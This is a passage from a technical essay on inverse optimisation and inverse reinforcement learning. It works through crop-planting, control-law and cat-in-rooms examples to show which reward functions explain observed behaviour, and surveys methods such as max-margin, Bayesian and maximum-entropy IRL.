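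Nell may still have preferences. Her household may eat exactly one bed of each crop, in which case her objective isn't a weighted sum, but a quadratic one that penalises both shortage and waste would fit her plan. Or she may have had only enough compost for two beds. With the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, the same plan is optimal whenever the two crops are equally valuable to her and worth growing. An observer who is wrong about the constraints will also infer the wrong values, as we did with the diner who had not noticed a dish on the menu. Chan and colleagues review methods that infer constraints as well as objectives, but these methods must infer more unknowns from the same decisions.

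The third possibility is that she made a mistake, and over many decisions some mistakes are almost certain. Suppose Nell planted two beds of tomatoes in each of three dry summers and four beds of beans in one ordinary summer. The dry summers require t₁ ≥ 2t₂ and t₁ ≥ 0, while the ordinary one requires t₂ ≥ t₁ and t₂ ≥ 0. Again only zero values fit, so because of one odd year we lose everything we had learned from the other three.

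Data-driven inverse optimisation deals with this by penalising suboptimality instead of forbidding it. For each decision, the observer computes how much better the decision maker could have done according to a candidate objective, and then chooses the objective with the smallest average loss:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x in Xᵢ of f(x, θ) − f(x̂ᵢ, θ) ],

where x̂ᵢ is the i-th decision and Xᵢ the options available at the time. Something has to exclude the zero objective, which makes every loss zero. If we require Nell's two values to be non-negative and to add up to 1, the four summers give t₁ = 2/3 and t₂ = 1/3. These values make all three dry summers optimal and treat the summer of beans as an error that cost her 1. For linear forward problems this version is again a linear programme.

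However, the choice of rule for excluding zero can greatly change what we infer Nell wants, even though each rule below only fixes the scale. Take the single plan (1, 1) again. If the values must be non-negative and add up to 1, the best fit is (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 1. If we allow negative values and require their absolute sizes to add up to 1, then (−0.5, −0.5) fits equally well, which would mean Nell dislikes both crops and planted too much. If we instead require their squares to add up to 1, the best fits are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which would mean she dislikes one crop and is indifferent to the other.

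An objective can also be scored by the distance between the observed decision and the nearest optimal one. According to Chan and colleagues, Aswani and co-authors showed that, under certain conditions, minimising this distance converges on the best available fit as the number of noisy decisions grows. It converges on the true parameters only under further assumptions that make them identifiable, such as a strictly convex cost. Minimising the distance is computationally hard in general, whereas the suboptimality loss is easy to minimise but has no such statistical guarantee. When all the decisions come from the same linear programme, at least one of the objectives that minimise the distance is a multiple of one of the constraints. The value (0.5, 0.5) above is an example, since it weights the crops in the same proportions as the limit on beds does. A small change in the data can then make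 the estimate jump from one constraint to another, so these methods can still fail Hadamard's third condition.

Inferred costs are sometimes useful even if they don't reflect anyone's values. In an application to colon cancer that Chan and colleagues describe, researchers represented care as a network of activities such as scans, consultations and treatments. They first looked for costs that made the pathways experts recommended as close as possible to the lowest-cost routes. Many sets of costs fitted equally well, so the researchers chose the set that best separated the low-cost routes of patients who had survived from the routes of patients who had died. They then used these costs to score how closely any patient's care had followed the recommended pathways.

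### Kalman's question about control laws

Control engineers had asked much the same question about systems that move continuously. In 1964, Kalman posed the problem of finding all the performance indices (objectives) for which a given control law is optimal. Unlike the classical inverse problem, this requires finding the whole inverse-feasible set.

Some deviations from a target, such as the tilt of a stick balanced on a fingertip, grow unless a control pushes them back. In the simplest model, a deviation x under a control u changes at the rate ẋ = x + u. A linear feedback law, u = −kx, pushes in proportion to the deviation and brings it back to zero if k is greater than 1. Kalman considered quadratic costs, which here have the form qx² + u², integrated over all future time, with q at least 0. The qx² term penalises deviation and the u² term penalises effort.

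For this system, the law with strength k is optimal when q = k² − 2k. If k = 3, then q = 3. But k = 1.5 would require q = −0.75, so no cost of Kalman's kind makes that law optimal, even though it steadies the stick. Kalman showed more generally that, for systems with a single control, a stable law is optimal if and only if its "return difference" has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency. Engineers find the return difference by cutting the feedback loop, sending in a unit signal and subtracting the returned signal from the original. Measurements could therefore refute the claim that a controller in this setting is optimising something.

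It stops being refutable if we allow slightly more general costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that every linear system with static feedback, where the control depends only on the present state, is optimal for some quadratic cost that includes a cross term, a product of state and control. We can see why from the stick. The cost

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x²

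is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise, so the law that Kalman's costs could not explain is now the unique optimum. If the cost may also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to every sufficiently smooth linear controller, including those with internal dynamics of their own.

Unlike a constant utility, which makes all behaviour optimal, this cost makes only one control law optimal. But it does so by penalising every departure from that law, so it contains no information about the controller beyond its behaviour. An observer who is free to choose the form of the objective can always find a cost like this, so its perfect fit is no evidence that the system was optimising anything.

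### When the costs are unique

Even among costs without cross terms, a feedback law seldom determines the cost. With four state variables and one control, the law has four coefficients, while the matrix that weights the states has ten. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs, quadratic or not, to lead to the same optimal law. More recently, researchers have studied what else an observer would need in order to find the cost matrices.

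In *Inverse Optimal Control Problem in the Non Autonomous Linear-Quadratic Case*, Jean and Maslovskaya (2024) give the observer more data than a single law. The observer sees the best path between every pair of starting and finishing points, for every length of time. They allow cross terms and show that every quadratic cost in their class is equivalent to one of the form (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), where K and R are matrices. In the stick example, 3x² + u² is equivalent to (u + 3x)². They differ by 6x² + 6xu, which equals 6xẋ, the rate at which 3x² changes. Over a whole path, this difference adds up to a quantity that depends only on the start and end points, so it cannot affect which path between them is best.

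Once we put the cost in this standard form and fix its scale, it is unique exactly when the problem doesn't split into independent parts. Suppose someone controls the heating in two separate buildings. Multiplying the whole cost for one building by ten, discomfort and fuel together, doesn't change the best way to heat either one, because no action trades one building against the other. A system with only one control cannot split in this way, so its standard cost is always unique. Jean and Maslovskaya also prove that, when the system and the cost do not change over time, the standard cost is generically unique. But the observer still recovers only a representative of a class of costs, and could not tell from paths alone whether the stick's controller minimises 3x² + u² or (u + 3x)².

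Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, exclude cross terms from the start because a cost with separate penalties for deviation and effort has a clearer practical meaning. They derive the exact conditions under which a cost of this form explains a control law over a fixed period, and a best approximation for cases where none does.

In *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) examine when the answer in this form is unique. Their cost has three matrices, one for effort, one for deviation along the way and one for deviation at the deadline. Multiplying all three by the same number never changes the law, so the observer has to know something in advance. If the observer knows both deviation matrices, the effort matrix is unique exactly when no control is always a fixed combination of the others. If the observer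 knows the effort matrix and one deviation matrix, the other is unique whenever the system is controllable, meaning that the controls can steer it from any state to any other. Knowing the effort matrix alone can also be enough, if the system is controllable and meets a further condition. An engineer who can measure the fuel a manoeuvre uses can apply these results, but it is harder to see how an observer would get the corresponding knowledge about a person reaching for a cup.

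### The inverse problem for a Markov decision process

The same linear-programming argument works for an agent in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. Chan and colleagues present a version from work by Erkin and co-authors in 2010. Let θ(s, a) be the unknown reward for taking action a in state s, and introduce another unknown, v(s), for the best expected return the agent can get from state s onwards. An observed policy π̂ is optimal exactly when there are values v such that

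v(s) ≥ θ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a,

with equality when a is the action that π̂ takes in s. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. The inequalities require that no action is worth more than v(s), and the equalities require that the agent's own action is worth exactly that much. As with Nell's prices, the observed behaviour shows which conditions hold with equality. Since the observer knows γ and the transition probabilities, every condition is linear in θ and v, and finding the nearest reward function to a prior guess under the 1-norm is again a linear programme.

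For the woman who walked past the corner bakery, these conditions give the same lower bound on x as before, but only because we knew all the other rewards. If the observer knows none of them, the inverse-feasible set is a cone that contains zero, as Nell's was. Chan and colleagues point out that in ordinary inverse optimisation, a normalisation usually fixes the scale easily. In an MDP, normalising leaves much more ambiguity, because the observer can assign any value v(s) to each state and still find rewards that satisfy every condition.

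## Which reward functions explain the same policy?

Under the conditions at the end of the last section, an observer can choose any value for each state of an MDP and still find rewards that match the agent's policy. We can describe this freedom exactly if the observer knows the environment, sees the whole policy and is sure that the agent makes no mistakes.

Suppose a cat lives in a flat with two rooms. At each step it can go to either room, and the discount factor is 0.9. We see that it always goes from room 1 to room 2 and then stays there.

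### Ng and Russell's condition

In the basic version of the condition that Ng and Russell derived in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the reward depends only on the agent's current state. The cat then has two unknown rewards, r₁ for each step it begins in room 1 and r₂ for each step it begins in room 2.

Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let V be the list of expected returns from each state under the observed policy. P\* is the table of transition probabilities under that policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Pₐ is the corresponding table for an agent that always takes action a.

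The return from a state is the reward there plus the discounted return from whichever state comes next. For all states at once,

V = R + γP\*V, and therefore V = (I − γP\*)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of the inverse matrix is the expected number of visits to one state by an agent that starts in another, with later visits discounted. A cat that starts in room 1 spends one step there and all later steps in room 2, which count for 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. So V₁ = r₁ + 9r₂. For a cat that starts in room 2, V₂ = 10r₂.

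A policy is optimal exactly when the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, begins the proof from this point. The agent gets the reward for its present state whichever action it takes, so that reward cancels and only the value of the next state matters. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when P\*V is at least PₐV in every row, for every action a. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

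(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

In both rooms, the cat's alternative leads to room 1 instead of room 2. Both inequalities therefore reduce to V₂ ≥ V₁, or 10r₂ ≥ r₁ + 9r₂, which simplifies to r₂ ≥ r₁. The rewards r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1 satisfy this, as do r₁ = −6 and r₂ = −5.

In a larger flat, the condition leaves more of the reward function undetermined. Suppose the flat has three rooms in a row, and the cat walks from room 1 through room 2 to room 3 and stays there. The inequalities then reduce to r₃ ≥ r₂ and 0.9r₃ + 0.1r₂ ≥ r₁. If r₁ is 0 and r₃ is 1, r₂ can be anything from −9 to 1. So the cat may like room 2 as much as room 3, or it may hate room 2 and pass through it only to reach room 3.

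### The shape of the answer

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the condition geometrically. Each reward function is a point with one coordinate for each state, and each inequality restricts the points to one side of a plane through the origin. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone, like the one for Nell's tomatoes and beans. The cone always contains the constant rewards, because every row of P\* and every row of Pₐ adds up to 1, so a constant cancels when we subtract one matrix from the other.

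When the reward depends only on the room, some policies are optimal only if every room has the same reward. Suppose another cat changes rooms at every step. Its choice in room 1 requires V₂ ≥ V₁ and its choice in room 2 requires V₁ ≥ V₂, so r₁ and r₂ must be equal, which makes the cat indifferent between staying and moving. But if the reward can depend on the whole step, we can give the cat 1 each time it changes rooms, and its policy becomes the only optimal one. Kreindler and Jameson's cross terms did the same for control laws, and in both cases the perfect fit is weak evidence that the agent has that objective.

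The two cats also differ in how much an observer must know about the environment. Some rewards satisfy the first cat's inequalities strictly, with a margin to spare. In such cases, Komanduru and Honorio show that an observer who estimates the transition probabilities from enough data can find a reward that really does make the policy optimal. With their method, the amount of data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and with the inverse square of the margin. For the restless cat, every reward that fits leaves a tie, and the smallest error in the estimates can break it. No finite amount of data is then sure to be enough. (They also describe a case in which no reward except zero fits, but this cannot happen, because constant rewards always fit.)

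### Scaling and potential shaping

Two rewards in the cone may have nothing in common except that they make the same policy optimal. However, some changes to a reward preserve the whole policy ordering, which is the ranking of all policies by expected return. To describe these changes, we now let the reward depend on the whole step, including the action and the next state.

Positive scaling is the simplest of these changes. If we multiply every reward by 3, we multiply every policy's expected return by 3, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the ranking.

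Potential shaping comes from work on training agents, where designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. These extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose the cat's true reward is 1 for each step that ends in room 2 and 0 for any other step. To encourage the cat to go to room 2, a trainer adds a bonus of 5 whenever it enters from room 1. A cat in room 2 can stay there for a return of 10. If it keeps leaving and coming back, it collects 6 on every second step, for a return of about 28, so the bonus teaches it to go in and out instead of staying.

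Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. A potential Φ gives each state a number, and the designer adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts that of the present one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent that gains something by entering a state now has to pay for it when it leaves or stays. To see that this preserves the ranking of policies, add up the extra rewards along any course of events that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

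[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term contains γΦ(s₁), which the second term subtracts. The second also contains γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. Because there are finitely many states, Φ is bounded, and γⁿ shrinks to zero, so the whole sum is −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

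Skalse and Abate also prove the converse. If a change to the reward shifts the return of every conceivable course of events by an amount that depends only on the starting state, then the change is potential shaping. The two equivalent costs for the balanced stick differed by a continuous version of potential shaping.

### The cat that seems to dislike room 2

Room 2 now has a potential of 20 and room 1 has a potential of 0. The cat's true reward is still 1 for each step that ends in room 2 and 0 otherwise.

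| Step | True reward | Potential term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter room 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 19 |
| Stay in room 2 | 1 | 18 − 20 = −2 | −1 |
| Leave room 2 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The optimal policy hasn't changed, although someone who read only the last column would probably say that the cat enjoys arriving in room 2, dislikes being there and stays because leaving is so unpleasant. From room 1, the cat can enter and stay for a return of 19 + 0.9 × (−10) = 10, which is better than the 0 it gets by never entering. Once inside, it gets −10 by staying for ever, which is better than the −20 + 0.9 × 10 = −11 it gets by leaving for one step and then coming back to stay.

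Other potentials suggest quite different motives for the cat. With a potential of −10 for room 2, the cat gets 10 for leaving, 2 for staying and −8 for entering. It still stays, because it would get −8 for coming back. With a potential of 10 for both rooms, every step that ends in room 2 has a reward of 0 and every step that ends in room 1 has a reward of −1, so the cat is only avoiding room 1. No comparison of the real cat's policies can show whether it is attracted to one room or repelled by the other.

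Under every version of the reward, the cat loses 1 by leaving room 2 for one step and then returning. The versions differ in how good it is to be in room 2. Under the true reward, the cat's expected return is 10 from either starting room. With the potential of 20, it is 10 from room 1 and −10 from room 2. We cannot infer from the policy ordering which starting room the cat would prefer, because the cat never chooses where it starts.

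Adding the same amount to every reward is also potential shaping. To subtract 1 from every step at a discount of 0.9, we give every state a potential of 10, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. So we can't tell from the cat's behaviour whether its life is pleasant or unpleasant overall. Adding a constant counts as potential shaping only if the activity goes on for ever. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) require a potential of zero in any state where the activity ends. If we added 5 to the reward for every step of the walk to the bakery, for example, the woman would have a reason to take a longer route.

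Shaping also explains why it doesn't matter whether we reward the cat for being in a room or for arriving there. Suppose each step earns a reward r(s) that depends on the room s where it begins. If we use r as the potential, the new reward is r(s) + γr(s′) − r(s) = γr(s′), which depends only on the room s′ where the step ends. Dividing by γ gives r(s′). The rewards of 0 and 1 that fitted Ng and Russell's condition therefore rank all the cat's policies the same way as its true reward here.

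*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the MDP, a designer who changes the reward in any way other than positive scaling and potential shaping may make a bad policy optimal. An observer who knows the transition probabilities has to allow for further changes to the reward that leave the optimal policies the same.

### Outcome redistribution

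Suppose the cat scratches at a cupboard door, and the door is equally likely to open or stay shut. Each of these pairs of rewards has an average of 1:

| Door opens | Door stays shut | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −8 | 10 | 1 |

An agent that maximises expected return treats the three pairs the same. The cat may not care about the door, may want it open, or may very much want it shut. As long as what follows each result stays the same, it scratches in all three cases or in none.

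Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states s′ of an action. It must keep the expected reward of each action in each state the same. An outcome that never happens contributes nothing to that expectation, so its reward can be any number. For example, if the cat never ends up in room 2 when it walks into room 1, we can set the reward for that outcome to a million without changing any policy's expected return.

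Ruth's choices at the canteen revealed how she valued B compared with A and C because we could offer her lotteries with different odds, but the cat's door has only one set of odds. If it opened 60 times in a hundred, the three pairs would average 1, 1.2 and −0.8, so which pair we choose can matter once the dynamics change.

Some researchers avoid outcome redistribution by writing the reward as a function of the state and action only. Scratching at the door then has a single reward, whatever the outcome, so there is nothing to redistribute. Within one environment, this doesn't change the ranking of policies, which depends only on the average reward over outcomes. But the observer still doesn't know whether the cat wants the door open, and a reward written this way can't represent that preference separately.

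### Why there are no other changes

Skalse and colleagues left open exactly how much the policy ordering reveals about the reward. Skalse and Abate have since shown that two reward functions order policies the same way in a given environment if and only if we can turn one into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and outcome redistribution.

The proof starts with a count of how often an agent following a given policy makes each kind of step, with later steps discounted. Together, these counts form the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that step. Expected return is therefore linear in the counts, just as expected utility is linear in the probabilities of a lottery.

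Because of this, two rewards rank all policies identically only if the expected returns under one are a positive multiple of those under the other, plus a constant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the same freedom for utilities. We can produce the multiple by scaling the reward and the constant by shaping it.

Outcome redistribution leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, and so does shaping if the potential averages zero over the starting states. Together, these changes form a linear subspace of the space of all rewards. Skalse and Abate show that this subspace has the same dimension as the space of all changes that preserve expected returns. Since the first lies inside the second, the two are the same, and no other changes preserve expected returns.

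We can use the same kind of count to see how much of a reward the policy ordering determines. With ten states and four actions, a reward function has 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Outcome redistribution can change it in 360 independent ways and potential shaping in another 10. That leaves 30 numbers, which the ordering determines only up to a common factor because of scaling.

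For the cat, the only two numbers left are the loss from spending a step in room 1 when it could have gone to room 2 and the loss from leaving room 2 for a step. We can find them by using the optimal return from each state as the potential. Every optimal action then has an expected reward of 0, and every other action has minus its loss. Both the cat's true reward and the strange one with 19 and −20 become 0 for any step into or within room 2, and −1 for the others. Two rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution if and only if these losses are the same, so we can test for this by comparing the losses.

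### What optimal behaviour leaves out

An observer of an optimal agent doesn't see the policy ordering, only which policies are at the top. Skalse and Abate show that this determines the reward only up to a larger class of changes, which they call optimality-preserving transformations. To make one, we first choose any number ψ(s) as the new value of each state. We then choose new rewards R′ so that, for every state s and action a,

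E[R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. The expectation is over the possible next states. These are almost the conditions for an MDP from the last section, with ψ in place of v. The only difference is that an action the agent would never take must now be strictly worse, whereas before it could also tie.

The new condition fixes which actions are worse than the best but not by how much. In the cat's case, we can keep the true reward for every step except leaving room 2, and change that one from 0 to −2. The cat still goes to room 2 and stays there. Its ranking of other policies changes, though, as we can see from the returns of a cat that starts in room 1:

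| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return with −2 for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Go to room 2 and stay | 10 | 10 |
| Change rooms at every step | 5.3 | −4.2 |
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | 0 |

Going back and forth is better than never visiting room 2 under the true reward, but worse under the new one. The cat never leaves room 2, so its behaviour can't show how much it would mind leaving or which of the two rejected policies it would prefer. We had the same difficulty with the diners who all ordered A.

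Skalse and Abate prove by a counting argument that this happens in almost every environment. In each room, the optimal actions can be going to room 1, going to room 2, or both. Two rooms therefore give nine patterns, so optimal behaviour can divide rewards into only nine groups. But the ratio between the cat's two losses can be any positive number, and each ratio gives a different ordering of policies. Some rewards with different orderings must therefore share a pattern.

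Knowing which actions are optimal is enough to rank all policies only in trivial cases. If there is one state and two actions, every policy is a mixture of the two, so a policy is better the more often it takes the better action. If every action is optimal in every state, all policies tie. If there is one state and three actions, two of them optimal, a policy is better the less often it takes the third.

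### Seeing one optimal policy out of several

So far, the observer has known every optimal action in each state, but an optimal agent may not take all of them. Suppose a third cat is indifferent between the rooms but habitually goes to room 2 and stays there. Every policy is optimal for this cat, and the one it follows is the same as that of a cat that loves room 2.

This is why the constant reward is so hard to exclude. If we knew that the cat took every optimal action at least occasionally, we could rule out a constant reward once we saw that it never went to room 1. Without that knowledge, we can't tell whether an action the cat never takes is worse or equally good. Ng and Russell's condition allows for this by using "at least" instead of "greater than", so it admits rewards under which other policies are also optimal.

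Skalse and Abate prove that the problem affects any agent that sometimes leaves out an optimal action. However the agent breaks ties, two rewards with different sets of optimal policies will lead to the same behaviour. In the cat example, there are nine possible patterns of optimal actions and nine patterns of behaviour. If the cat's behaviour always includes every optimal action, each pattern of behaviour corresponds to one set of optimal policies. But if an indifferent cat only goes to room 2, it behaves the same as a cat for which going to room 2 is the only optimal action.

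Observers also often see what an agent did without seeing what it would have done elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues analyse this case too. The reward is almost unrestricted in states that an optimal agent never visits. Suppose the flat has a balcony that the cat can reach from room 2 but never does. Each step on the balcony could be worth 1,000 to the cat. If it could stay there for ever, the balcony would be worth 10,000, or 9,000 from one step away. The cat would then stay inside only if the reward for stepping outside were below −8,990. Such rewards would be strange, but they fit the observed behaviour. If we assumed instead that rewards depend only on the state, we could conclude that the balcony is no better than room 2.

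### What is harmless in the same environment?

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what we want the reward for. Suppose we build a mechanical cat to live in the same flat, with the same discount factor, and give it a reward inferred from the real cat's behaviour. If we know all the real cat's optimal actions and the mechanical cat finds an optimal policy for its reward, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. The mechanical cat goes to room 2 and stays there whether it has the reward with 19 and −20 or the one with −2 for leaving.

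Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the whole ordering of policies. Scaling, potential shaping and outcome redistribution are still harmless when a machine can't find an optimal policy, because a policy that is second best under one reward is also second best under the other. The rest of the ambiguity can lead such a machine to choose a worse policy. For example, if it has to choose between going back and forth and staying in room 1, the reward with −2 for leaving makes it choose the policy that the real cat would like less.

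If we have seen only one of several optimal policies, even a perfect optimiser may choose the wrong one. For example, if we infer a constant reward, the machine could stay in room 1 forever and still be optimal under that reward. We can avoid this by telling the machine to copy the observed policy, but then it makes no use of the inferred reward.

Potential shaping can mislead someone who wants to understand the cat. Two rewards can rank every policy identically even though "the cat dislikes being in room 2" is a natural reading of one and false of the other. Some claims hold for every reward with the same optimal policies, for example that the cat would lose something by leaving room 2. Other claims hold for every reward with the same policy ordering, but optimal behaviour alone can't establish them. One example is that the cat would lose as much by leaving room 2 for a step as by waiting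 a step in room 1. An agent that makes mistakes may give us evidence about losses of this kind, if we know how its mistakes depend on the size of the loss.

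## How do algorithms pick one reward, and does randomness in behaviour help?

A machine that has to act on an inferred reward usually needs a single reward function, but perfect behaviour is consistent with a cone of them. Most IRL algorithms therefore add a rule for choosing one. Every reward in the cone fits the behaviour equally well, so anything the rule adds to what we infer about the agent comes from the rule's designer.

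### The largest margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell offered some "natural heuristics". They preferred rewards that make the observed policy better than its alternatives by as much as possible, and they also preferred small rewards. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the rule out in full. In each state, we take the value of the next state under the agent's own action and subtract its value under the best alternative. We then choose the reward, among those that make the policy optimal, that solves

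maximise (the sum of these margins over all states) − λ × (the sum of |r(s)| over all states).

No reward may exceed a fixed size, because otherwise we could enlarge the margins for ever by scaling up the rewards.

The penalty λ can matter a great deal. Take the cat that walks from room 1 through room 2 to room 3 and stays there. Suppose it can stay in a room or move to a neighbouring one, and that every reward lies between −1 and 1. The margin is 0.9r₃ + 0.1r₂ − r₁ in room 1 and r₃ − r₂ in each of the other rooms, so the sum is 2.9r₃ − 1.9r₂ − r₁. A reward is worth having only if its coefficient is larger than the penalty:

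| Penalty λ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cat does the same thing in all four rows. With a penalty of 1.5, it seems to dislike room 2 and not mind room 1, but with a penalty of 2.5, it is indifferent between them.

Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a penalty threshold above which the inferred reward is zero, and they suggest setting the penalty just below it, which gives the simplest reward. For the cat, this means a single reward in room 3. That is a sensible guess for an agent with one goal, but the method would give the same answer for a cat that hated room 2.

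The rule can work well in simulation. On a 16 by 16 grid, Zhu and colleagues inferred a reward whose cosine similarity to the true one was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random guess scores about 0. The best policy for the inferred reward agreed with the true one in 94 per cent of squares. They also simulated a snake chasing food that reappears in a random square each time the snake eats it. The snake's record contains conflicting moves, so a single reward inferred from the whole record is likely to be zero. They split the record each time the food moved and inferred a separate reward for each stretch, but this requires the observer to know or estimate when the goal changed.

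### Doing as well as the expert

Abbeel and Ng avoided the choice in 2004. As we saw at the start, a learner can get the same return as the expert by matching the expert's discounted feature totals, without knowing the expert's weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a procedure for matching them:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
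3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until no weights give the expert a margin of more than some small ε.

The weights in step 2 serve only to find the next policy. They reflect where the learner still does worse than the expert. When the procedure stops, some mixture of the policies on the list comes within ε of the expert's totals. The number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

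A mixture of policies can look unlike the expert. Suppose a driver spends half of each trip in the left lane and half in the right. A learner could match these averages by tossing a coin before each trip and then staying in one lane throughout. The learner does as well as the driver if the driver cares only about lane position, but may do worse if the driver also cares about something missing from the list of features. Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall is at most proportional to the largest reward that the features miss in any state. The main assumption is therefore the list of features, which the observer has to write before seeing how the expert behaves.

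### Letting a prior decide

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability for every reward function. The observer starts with a prior, P(R), which gives the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R).

The middle term, the likelihood, comes from assuming that the agent is roughly Boltzmann-rational. The agent can make mistakes, and the observer does not need to know its whole policy, because each observed action changes the probabilities a little.

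If two rewards predict the same behaviour, however, their likelihoods are equal, so observations never change their relative probability. Consider the cat in the two-room flat, with a reward of 1 for each step that ends in room 2, and the shaped version with 19 for entering, −1 for staying and −20 for leaving. Suppose our prior is Laplacian, meaning that the probability of each reward falls exponentially with its size. The sizes add up to 2 for the first version and 40 for the second, so with a scale of 1 the first is e³⁸ times as probable under the prior, and it is still e³⁸ times as probable after a million observations. But the version in which the cat only avoids room 1, with −1 for each step that ends there, also adds up to 2, so attraction to room 2 and avoidance of room 1 remain equally probable whatever we observe.

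Ramachandran and Amir discuss which priors suit which problems. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior is reasonable. For a planning task with a few goals, they suggest a prior that favours very high and very low rewards over those in between. For an adventure game, they used one in which similar states tend to have related rewards, because a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. Such knowledge can be good evidence about an agent, but it doesn't come from the agent's behaviour.

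They also proved that, if the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so its penalty on the size of rewards acts as that prior. Choi and Kim showed in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several other methods also find the most probable reward, each for some combination of prior and likelihood.

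When a method returns a probability distribution over rewards, it isn't obvious which reward to report. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner should act on the mean reward to lose as little value as possible on average. Choi and Kim object that the mean can contradict the behaviour it was inferred from. In their example, five states form a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action usually moves the agent to the right, the other sends it back to the left end, and the optimal agent always chooses the first. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the second action was best at the left end under the mean reward. I think both sides are right. If we believe the agent makes mistakes, a few observed actions are weak evidence and the prior can outweigh them. If we are sure it doesn't, a likelihood that allows for mistakes is the wrong one to use.

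Choi and Kim also compared several methods on simulated agents whose true weights came from a Gaussian distribution. On one set of grids, a margin method with a matching Gaussian prior missed the true weights by 0.85 on average, but its policies lost 10.74 in value. The maximum-entropy method, described below, missed the weights by 6.05, but its policies lost 0.33. Some of that 6.05 may be a harmless difference in scale, which their measure of distance doesn't remove. They attribute the margin method's poor policies to the small amount of data. Still, ranking the two methods by their policies gives the opposite order from ranking them by their weights.

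Computation is the main practical difficulty, because checking a candidate reward normally means solving the forward problem for it. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the work by updating the previous optimal policy instead of starting again. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampling method that has much simpler steps and also works in continuous state spaces.

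### Maximum entropy

Matching feature averages leaves a second ambiguity, because many patterns of behaviour have the same averages. Suppose a taxi driver has three routes to the station, with one, two and three turns, and makes 1.4 turns per trip on average. The driver might take the first route on 80 per cent of trips and the third on the rest, or the first on 60 per cent and the second on the rest. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) set out to remove this ambiguity in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

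Ziebart and colleagues choose the pattern with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The reasoning is that any other pattern would favour some routes for reasons that the averages don't support. The result has a simple form. If f(ζ) lists the feature totals along a path ζ, and θ lists the weights, then

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward.

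To find the weights, we compare the expert's average feature totals, f̃, with those that the model predicts, and repeat a small step:

θ ← θ + η (f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)),

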